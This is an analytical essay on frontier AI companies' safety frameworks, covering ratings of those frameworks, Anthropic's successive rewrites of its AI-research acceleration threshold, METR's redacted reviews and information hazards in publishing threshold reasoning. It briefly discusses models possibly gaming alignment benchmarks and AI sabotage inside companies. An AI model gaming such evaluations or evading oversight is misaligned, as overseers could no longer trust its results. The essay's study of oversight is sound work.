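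Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, scores companies on their overall work to avert catastrophes, including their safety research, their frameworks and the reports they release with their models. The reasons behind a threshold can presumably account for only a small part of that score.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford research centre, measures how open developers are about their models more broadly, including the data and computing power behind them, so it is less useful here than its name suggests. When its first edition came out in October 2023, Anthropic had the only safety framework, so the index could hardly have compared companies' reasons for their thresholds.

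In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric that grades safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. A company that gives no reason for a threshold could lose marks on at least two of them: transparency, and credibility, which concerns whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Their paper suggested applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies or audits. Unlike the other ratings, an audit could give a company credit for reasons it had never published, if the auditor had access to its files. The paper did not grade any companies, so the rubric has not yet put pressure on any of them.

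### How far to trust the marks

The ratings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead, grading its framework C and Meta's C-. SaferAI explains that it grades explicit commitments. Meta publishes its threat scenarios and says more about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind often writes that it "may" do something. AI Lab Watch gives credit for work such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does much more.

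This explains most of the disagreement, but SaferAI's ranking of the two is also very fragile. Their average scores across the four subjects differ by about three-quarters of a point. Giving Google DeepMind 25% instead of 10% for justifying its exclusions would have been enough to close the gap. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, so a difference of a point or two means little.

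The choice of standard affects scores even more. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 policies that the British government had set out for frontier AI, and the best of them met 82%. The highest score SaferAI gave was 34%. The two exercises covered different documents and asked different questions, but a newspaper could report either as a finding about how seriously AI companies take safety. The Centre sensibly put its scores in an open spreadsheet, where readers can change them and see how the totals move.

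SaferAI's researchers adapted their rating criteria from a framework by Campos and colleagues, also produced at SaferAI, so a high score means roughly that a company does what SaferAI recommends. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as it discloses in a footnote, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 may have earned that rank, since a company that takes advice from risk specialists ought to end up with a better document. But SaferAI had a conflict of interest in scoring a framework it helped write against its own criteria, and it would have been better for someone else to score it.

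A more basic limitation is that SaferAI scores what companies write, not what they do. SaferAI acknowledges this and cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. The ratings can also miss cautious behavior. OpenAI's decision to pause work on Astra in August 2026 wouldn't have changed its score, because the text of its framework stayed the same.

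SaferAI also marks whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. A company could score well for a clearly defined threshold set so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. A published rationale would help expose such a threshold, but a company loses very little by omitting one. The Future of Life Institute has a similar problem, because it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

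Some of the scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten and then revised several times. Google DeepMind has also replaced the framework that scored 20%. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The study's figures are best read as a record of what companies had published by the end of 2025.

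### Does a low score change anything?

The raters hope that their ratings will push companies to improve. The two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and the Leverhulme Centre writes of encouraging a "race to the top".

The scores show little sign of this. Between SaferAI's ratings of mid-2025 and the study published that December, Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Google DeepMind and xAI had both revised their frameworks in between, and the revisions lowered their scores on several criteria.

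It's risky to treat a rising score as evidence that a company has improved, at least on a single criterion. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (July 2025), which reproduces SaferAI's scores, gives none of the five companies more than 10% for justifying the risks they leave out. In the later study, OpenAI has 50% and Anthropic 25%. But OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's version 2.2 from May, so it's very unlikely that either company changed its text in response to the low scores. The researchers probably changed the criterion or their judgment.

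Meta is a better candidate. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to C- in July 2026, and the institute praised it for publishing more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. Such detail would belong in a threshold rationale. However, the 2025 edition already mentioned a new Meta framework, so at least some of the work came before the D+. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the European Code of Practice, so a company trying only to comply with the Code would probably raise its SaferAI score too.

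There is also evidence that companies can disregard bad grades. The reviewers for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. In the same six months, Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, so the retreat doesn't seem to have hurt it much with the reviewers. xAI's grade fell from D+ to D, and for the first time since the index began, the company didn't return the institute's survey.

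The clearest case of a rater influencing a framework is G42's, which SaferAI advised on during drafting. Even so, G42 scored 0% for consulting anyone about its risk tolerance and 0% for justifying that tolerance against other industries, and it published almost nothing about how it decided what level of risk was acceptable. SaferAI may not have worked on those parts, or G42 may have declined to add them.

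## What happens when a developer changes a threshold in public?

Low grades don't seem to influence companies much, but they do change their thresholds for other reasons. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026. It keeps old versions of its policy online, so anyone can compare the wording and ask whether the company had learned something or was making the policy easier to comply with.

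The threshold concerns models that do AI research. The fear is that such models would help build better ones, which would speed up the research again. Anthropic's policy also mentions other sensitive fields, such as energy and weapons development. It focuses on AI research because that work suits current models and is easier to assess, and because faster AI progress could bring on the other threats very quickly.

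### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have to protect the model against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. A model crossed the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic would then have to protect the model against at least theft by governments.

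Anthropic had separated the two levels that March, in version 2.1, to clarify which thresholds needed more than its existing safeguards. Version 2.2 did not change them.

The lower threshold soon became hard to apply. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company's full tests couldn't show that the model was below it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had reached the top of most tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff in that month's Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the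 evidence inadequate.

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is close to the old higher threshold, and the junior researcher no longer appears in the table.

Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This argument is a reason to promise less when a model crosses a threshold, but it has little to do with where the threshold should be. A company that doubts the value of pausing alone may still want to know when its models can do a junior researcher's job.

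The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped a threshold just as it was struggling to show that a model was below it. A more innocent explanation is that a threshold nobody can test makes a poor trigger, but a doubling of AI progress is hardly easier to test. Part of the old requirement survived in a separate version 3.0 threshold on opportunities for sabotage, which calls for a strong argument that AI systems inside a company won't do lasting damage. Anthropic also noted that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" research thresholds with lighter requirements, a description that fits the threshold it had just removed.

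### A clarification that changed the test

After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, readers pointed out that "compress two years of progress" could mean either that AI's overall abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the first meaning. That standard is probably harder to meet, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

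Under the new wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's aggregate capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect if AI weren't contributing much to the research.
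- It is plausible that automation accounts for a large part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, so that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic said that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

It is hard to agree on whether the change raised the threshold. Version 3.0 compared progress with a fixed baseline, the years 2018 to 2024, which outsiders could try to measure. Version 3.1 compares it with the progress that would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe. If larger computers would have sped up progress anyway, the new baseline is higher than the old one, and so is the threshold.

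Another change works in the opposite direction. The threshold in version 3.0 depended on what "a model" could do, whereas in version 3.1 it depends on what Anthropic expects, so the company can meet it before any existing model does. Anthropic's announcement that November relied on this wording.

### Why twice as fast means 81-fold

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" in a footnote with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit of it 3 times as useful. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale has to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Growing 18-fold, or twice 9, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

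The example also shows why doubling the pace of overall progress differs from doubling what researchers achieve. Suppose AI speeds up the search for better methods but computing power still grows 3-fold a year. To reach 81-fold overall, better methods would have to contribute 27-fold, which is three normal years of such gains in one year (3 × 3 × 3). Research on methods would then have to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

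The table applies the same arithmetic to other speeds, using the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's example.

| Pace compared with normal | Growth in effective scale in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 9-fold |
| 1.3 | 17-fold |
| 1.97 | 76-fold |
| 2 (the threshold) | 81-fold |
| 3 | 729-fold |

### A second yardstick in July

On 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added another baseline to the test. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained for at least three generations of models without such help. Continuing the trend must also now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

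Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic would expect 9-fold growth a year without AI's help but once saw 12-fold growth sustained over three generations. The threshold would have been 9 × 9 = 81-fold in April and 12 × 12 = 144-fold in July, so a year of 100-fold growth would have met the April test for speed but not the July one. If the past rate were below 9-fold, the threshold would have stayed at 81-fold. The new baseline can therefore raise the threshold but can't lower it.

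There is still a decent argument for using a historical record. The expected rate is a guess, and a historical record protects against the false alarms that would follow if the guess were too low. It doesn't protect against a guess that is too high, though, and a company that would rather not cross its threshold has more reason to guess high.

In its changelog, Anthropic attributed the July revision to issues that had "come up in discussion". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has one subsection on the new research threshold and another on the revised threshold for novel weapons. California requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, but it isn't clear that this duty covers the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic handles the state's requirements in separate documents.

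### 1.97 against 2

The July wording mattered almost at once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

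In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could see. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

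METR wasn't sure that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, fairly small differences in wording could change the answer. If the April text was easier to satisfy, some of those researchers might have leaned the other way under it.

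METR also published a wider study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). The study's main finding was that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution was probably responsible for most of the increase.

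On the 9-fold baseline, that range runs from 17-fold to 729-fold growth a year. Nobody can tell from this evidence whether a threshold of exactly 2 has been passed. METR also uses a different comparison period from version 3.0, which uses 2018 to 2024, so "twice as fast" means something different in METR's study than in that policy.

### What the critics made of it

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as METR's view, went further than the review. From her reading of the October study and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the July models, so their view does not really conflict with hers.

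Mowshowitz found the result grim but unsurprising, and criticised people who were surprised by it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. By Mowshowitz's account, the published estimates had already been climbing. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5. An estimate of around 1.7, from the documentation for a Haiku model, rose to about 1.9 once he included newer internal models. People who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. This limits how useful even a well-worded threshold is to outsiders, because they may never have seen the models that would show it had been crossed.

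Brinsa objected that the public version of the August report contained a verdict, while the doubts appeared only in the version METR received. Mowshowitz had earlier discussed the same report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", he observed that the threshold definitions had gone from simple statements to much more specific ones.

All of these people disagreed about fairly definite points, namely a factor of 2, a baseline and a date. Critics of OpenAI's threshold for "meaningful" help to novices have nothing so definite to argue about.

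### Meeting a threshold with models that don't exist yet

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It did so in the prospectus it had filed with American securities regulators. Zinner compared three versions of the passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
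- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

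As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. Test scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always be late. This is the strongest argument for the April wording, and it counts against the view that every edit to the threshold was meant to postpone it.

But expectations are harder to check than results. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the page where it logs changes to its policy. The latest entry on that page was still the August report, so someone who followed only that page would have missed the most important development in the policy.

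It is also unclear what Anthropic must do as a result of the determination. Under version 2.2, crossing the higher threshold would have required protection against theft by governments. Since version 3.0, the table has listed Anthropic's own plans, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Stricter measures appear as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The threshold is also supposed to identify the "highly capable" models covered by the policy's rules on outside review, but the November determination doesn't apply to any particular model. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

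### The threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its stated reason was "to better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic's old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, for example a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current threshold covers models that could replace the scarce specialists such a project needs, from designing the agent to spreading it. The harm now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, and Anthropic compares the help a model gives with the help available from the best AI models of 2023.

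Two hypothetical models show how the old and new thresholds differ. The first greatly helps a team with an agent ten times as deadly as COVID-19, but the team still has to recruit a specialist to get from design to deployment. This model crosses the old threshold but not the new one. The second replaces the specialist entirely, but for an agent about as bad as COVID-19. It crosses the new threshold but probably not the old one, because the harm isn't "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

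The threshold became stricter about harm and more lenient about help. Which effect matters more depends on what models can do now, which Anthropic is much better placed to know than its readers. The phrase "better track the threat model" could describe either a tightening or a loosening. The new text is more helpful because it names scarce expertise as the main barrier.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

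The beta version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had thresholds in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and said it would deal with that risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political uses, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release over testing beforehand is arguably a good reason to drop its persuasion thresholds. But it would have been just as good a reason in 2023, when OpenAI decided that persuasion did need thresholds. OpenAI could have explained what it learned in the sixteen months in between. It might have found that its persuasion tests predicted nothing, or that its models were nearing a level that would have delayed a release. The published reason fits both possibilities, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI learned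 that the tests didn't work or loosened its standards to avoid a delay.

The same revision added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. The clause changes what a threshold requires without changing its wording, so someone comparing only the definitions of High and Critical would miss it. Anthropic's policy also has commitments that depend on competitors, but they work in the opposite direction. Anthropic promises to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

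SaferAI, which compared successive versions of several companies' frameworks, found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification.

### What a change log would have to contain

A company may raise a threshold for a good reason, such as discovering that it was needlessly low, or lower one only to look careful. The request in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people judge revisions on their merits is reasonable, but people can do that only if they can see the reasons for each revision. The cases above suggest what a log of changes should record.

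| What the log records | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| The old and new wording side by side, including deletions | Anthropic's index lists marked-up copies for several small revisions but none for version 3.0, which dropped the junior-researcher threshold |
| The finding or objection behind the change, and who raised it | Anthropic said that the July issues had "come up in discussion" |
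| Whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach | Anthropic called the April edits insignificant, though they moved the threshold in both directions |
| How current models fare under both wordings | Anthropic's speed-up was already close to 2 in July |
| What the company must do after a crossing, before and after the change | OpenAI's clause on rivals left its threshold definitions untouched |

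The fourth row would help most. If every existing model gets the same result under the old and new texts, readers have a little less reason to doubt the company's motives. If one model would have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one, the company has to defend that model, which is much harder than defending the wording. Anthropic could have published such a comparison in July without revealing how it trains its models, because each model's result is only "yes", "no" or "can't tell". OpenAI will have the same opportunity with Astra when it publishes its new framework.

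When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it published a frank list of where it had fallen short of the first version. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic thought rushed tests would be worse. A sceptic could object that doubling the interval was more than a three-day delay called for, but readers can judge that because Anthropic published the lapse, the change and the reason together.

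Threshold changes are hardest to catch when the policy's text stays the same. In the same log, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the tasks its first policy specified for testing how independently models could act, although one could read that policy as requiring a formal amendment first. A forum commenter had made a similar complaint in *My reading of Anthropic’s ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted*, arguing that Anthropic was treating a binding threshold as a mere "yellow line", or early warning. ("ARA" stands for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model that can copy itself and keep itself running.) No model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic hadn't broken its policy. The commenter thought the old threshold might well have been too low, but that Anthropic should have raised it officially.

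## How much of the reasoning can be published without revealing hazardous detail?

A change log of that kind would contain mostly wording and verdicts, which are of little use to an attacker. The reasons behind a threshold can be more dangerous to publish. The best argument for a biological threshold would name the step at which most attackers fail today and explain how a model could get them past it, and both would be useful to an attacker. Cyber thresholds have the same problem, because a convincing account of why a slightly weaker model is safe would describe the part of an attack that the model can't yet do.

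Developers have a good reason to withhold the hazardous parts of a rationale, but they can also use it as an excuse to withhold the rest. An outsider can't easily tell whether a given omission is justified.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

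Bostrom divides information hazards into types, and a threshold rationale could involve several. The genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen is a data hazard because the specifics themselves are dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous too, if a capable person could work out the specifics. Pointing out which of many known facts matter creates an attention hazard.

Data hazards such as laboratory protocols are easy to leave out, since nobody needs them to judge where a threshold should be. Attention hazards are harder to avoid, because a company could write a threat model entirely from published papers and still show attackers which dozen, out of many thousands, worry the experts. The fact that information is already online is therefore a weaker defence of publishing it than it sounds. But a company could also call almost anything an attention hazard, even its worry about novices.

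Publication is also irreversible. Conjecture, an AI company, tells staff in its internal *Information Hazard Policy* to assume that anything they make public stays public permanently. A developer that withholds too much can publish the rest later, which is a reason for caution in doubtful cases. Until then, though, the company goes on applying a threshold that nobody outside can challenge.

### Sorting the parts of a rationale

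Most of the nine parts of a full rationale contain little that would help an attacker. Most of the hazardous detail is in the threat model, the link between capability and harm, and the evidence.

| Part of the rationale | What a developer could publish | What it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to be prevented, and risk tolerance | All of it | Nothing |
| Safety margin | Its size and the reason for it | The test questions behind it |
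| People consulted | Names and employers, if they agree, and roughly what the developer asked them | Names of anyone whom publicity would endanger |
| Dissent | How many disagreed, and whether they wanted the threshold higher or lower | Any overlooked route to harm that a dissenter described |
| Alternatives rejected | The other wordings, and general objections to them | Objections that depend on a specific technique |
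| Threat model | The kind of attacker, the kind of harm and the broad stages | The steps in detail, with materials and methods |
| Link from ability to harm | Estimated success rates with and without the model | Which obstacle the model removes, and how |
| Evidence | How each study worked, its size and its overall result | Tasks, transcripts and answers |
| Conditions for revision | The kinds of finding that would move the threshold | A specific discovery that would make attacks easier |

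Most of the reasons developers leave out today belong in the middle column. OpenAI could say why it compares its models with the tools of 2021 rather than those of 2023, and Anthropic could say why it chose science graduates, without describing any laboratory steps. If an expert worries about harassment or approaches from foreign spies, the developer could name only the expert's institution or give the number of people it asked. Publishing a risk tolerance might embarrass a company, but that is a different problem from helping an attacker.

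Companies have already published some reasons at a safe level of detail. Anthropic has said, in very broad terms, that scarce human expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. The Frontier Model Forum lists the tasks that its members think are worth testing, such as generating ideas, acquiring materials, troubleshooting designs and carrying out research independently. An attacker learns almost nothing from that list, and a biosecurity expert doesn't learn much either, because the Forum doesn't say which task it thinks is hardest.

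Developers can share more specific material with a limited audience. For example, if a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific pathways and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats.

### Showing the arithmetic without the bottleneck

A developer could publish more of its calculation than one might expect. Take the invented agent for which 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI. Suppose experts divide an attempt into five stages and estimate the chance that a novice who reaches each stage gets through it. Their invented estimates are 50%, 40%, 10%, 25% and 20%. Multiplying them gives the overall rate:

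0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose a model raises the third figure from 10% to 40% and leaves the others alone. The overall rate rises to 0.4%, four times the baseline. That is far over the threshold in the earlier example, which was 1.5 times the baseline. The developer could show this at three levels of detail.

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can check | What an attacker learns |
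|---|---|---|
| Only the totals, 0.1% and 0.4% | Whether the rise exceeds the stated tolerance | That the model helps a lot |
| The five chances in order of size, without naming the stages | Also the multiplication, and whether the rise comes from one stage or several | That one stage is much harder than the others |
| The five chances with the stages named | Also whether each estimate is plausible | Which stage to concentrate on, and that the model helps with it |

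The second option works because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their product. Readers can see that the developer did the calculation and that the threshold depends heavily on one estimate.

If a developer doesn't name the hard stage, a microbiologist who thinks that novices do better than 10% at it can't object to the estimate unless she has confidential access. Publishing even the totals carries a small risk, because attackers learn that the unprotected model is useful to them, though a developer already reveals this when it announces that a model has reached a threshold.

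### Cut-offs and test questions

People sometimes argue for secrecy on grounds unrelated to attackers. If the exact test score that triggers safeguards is public, they say, developers can train their models to come out on the right side of it. This is a weak reason for a developer to hide its own cut-offs, because the developer wrote the test and can train against it whether or not the public sees it.

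Secrecy does help against other developers, and against accidental leaks into training data, which OpenAI suspected in the case of Astra's public hacking test. Leaked answers to a test of dangerous ability make a model look more dangerous than it is, so they usually cause a false alarm. With tests of good behaviour, the risk is that a model looks safer than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that the companies report.

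These problems come from the questions, not from the cut-off or the reason for it. OpenAI published the cut-off for its protein test and partly explained how it chose it, and as far as anyone can tell this did no harm. A developer could also release questions once it stops using them, and let an outside body hold a second set that the developer never sees.

If a company published how many suspicious requests an account can make before triggering an alarm, an attacker could stay just below that number. But alarm settings belong to the explanation of the safeguards, so a company can keep them secret and still explain why it set a capability threshold at a certain level.

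### Who may remove what

The main commitments and laws all let companies remove passages from what they publish. They differ in whether readers find out that something is missing and whether anyone else sees the full text.

| Instrument | Accepted grounds for removal | Must the company disclose the gap? | Who else sees the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Increased risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm outweighs the benefit to society | No such duty | Trusted actors such as the home government, "as appropriate" |
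| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Yes, with its character and justification, as far as those concerns allow | Nobody routinely, but the company must keep the text for five years |
| EU Code of Practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, or sensitive commercial information | Apparently not | The AI Office |
| Anthropic's policy, for Risk Reports | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, among others | Yes, each one, usually with a brief reason | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers when there is a review |

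The Seoul text, as published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, seems to require companies to weigh commercial secrets against the public benefit of disclosure, but to let them withhold information that would increase risk without doing so. A company that wants to protect a trade secret therefore has an incentive to describe it as dangerous, and nobody is responsible for checking that claim.

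According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's rule allows redactions for trade secrets as well as for cybersecurity and national security, so a company can protect a commercial secret without being tempted to disguise it. The company doesn't have to show that secrecy matters more than the public's interest in the information, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. It must also keep the removed text, so the Attorney General could later compare that text with the description, and a false description might break the law's ban on misleading statements.

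In Europe, the AI Office gets the unredacted framework, so its officials can compare it with the published version straight away. The public can't, and the Code doesn't require the Office to say whether it thought a redaction was fair.

These rules apply only to reasons a company has written down, so a developer that never recorded why it chose novices has nothing to redact and no gap to disclose. Since California apparently doesn't require reasons for a first threshold, a company there can avoid having to justify a redaction by leaving its reasons out entirely.

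### Anthropic's rule about reviewers

Anthropic's policy does the most to expose redactions that are justified on safety grounds but protect commercial secrets. Under the policy, outside reviewers publish their views on the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, and whether they fairly balance Anthropic's interests against the public's. The reviewers also say whether anything left out of the public version is relevant to their own disagreements with the report.

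Anthropic may withhold text from these reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. In a footnote, it rules out withholding anything merely because it is sensitive or might leak. This means Anthropic thinks a small, carefully chosen audience can be trusted with even the hazardous parts of its reasoning.

The scheme still has gaps. Anthropic only has to call in reviewers in the limited circumstances described earlier, and according to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review as of August 2026. Reviewers also can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. More importantly, they judge Risk Reports, not the thresholds.

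The reasons given for redactions can also be too brief. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Both reasons are respectable, but readers can't tell from this notice alone which one applies to which passage. The contents list of that month's Risk Report shows one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". Labeling each gap "misuse" or "commercial" would reveal almost nothing to an attacker and would let readers count how often the company relied on each reason.

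Readers need this to trust the rest of a report. Mowshowitz found the August 2026 Risk Report moderately reassuring overall, but only assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### What METR could say in 2026

METR has tested this kind of arrangement with Anthropic over several rounds, and the terms have changed. In the first round, which produced Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR and an internal Anthropic team saw all the text withheld from the public, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR again received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, including five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version.

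The terms for the next review were stricter in one respect, because Anthropic could veto publication altogether as well as redact sensitive information from METR's text. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and it had not. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto. A veto is much worse for readers than a redaction, because a vetoed review might leave no public trace. Anthropic had reduced that danger by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was working on a review.

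METR's confidential access also led to a correction. Anthropic had reported that nobody in its staff survey believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the junior-researcher threshold, but METR learned in private correspondence that one employee had never directly answered the question. METR raised the point and later dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording. Publishing the correction revealed nothing an attacker could use.

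In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the METR team has six people with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over what they publish.

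Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the two documents that METR published on 5 November. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence for them, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

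Because METR has the right to say what its findings depended on, readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they still can't weigh the evidence themselves. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

Anthropic made these redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be commercial. It could also be safety, if one believes that faster rivals make a catastrophe more likely. It may well be both, in which case sorting redactions into "commercial" and "safety" won't settle whether these were justified. A reviewer would have to ask how much the public lost, as Anthropic asks reviewers to do in its own policy.

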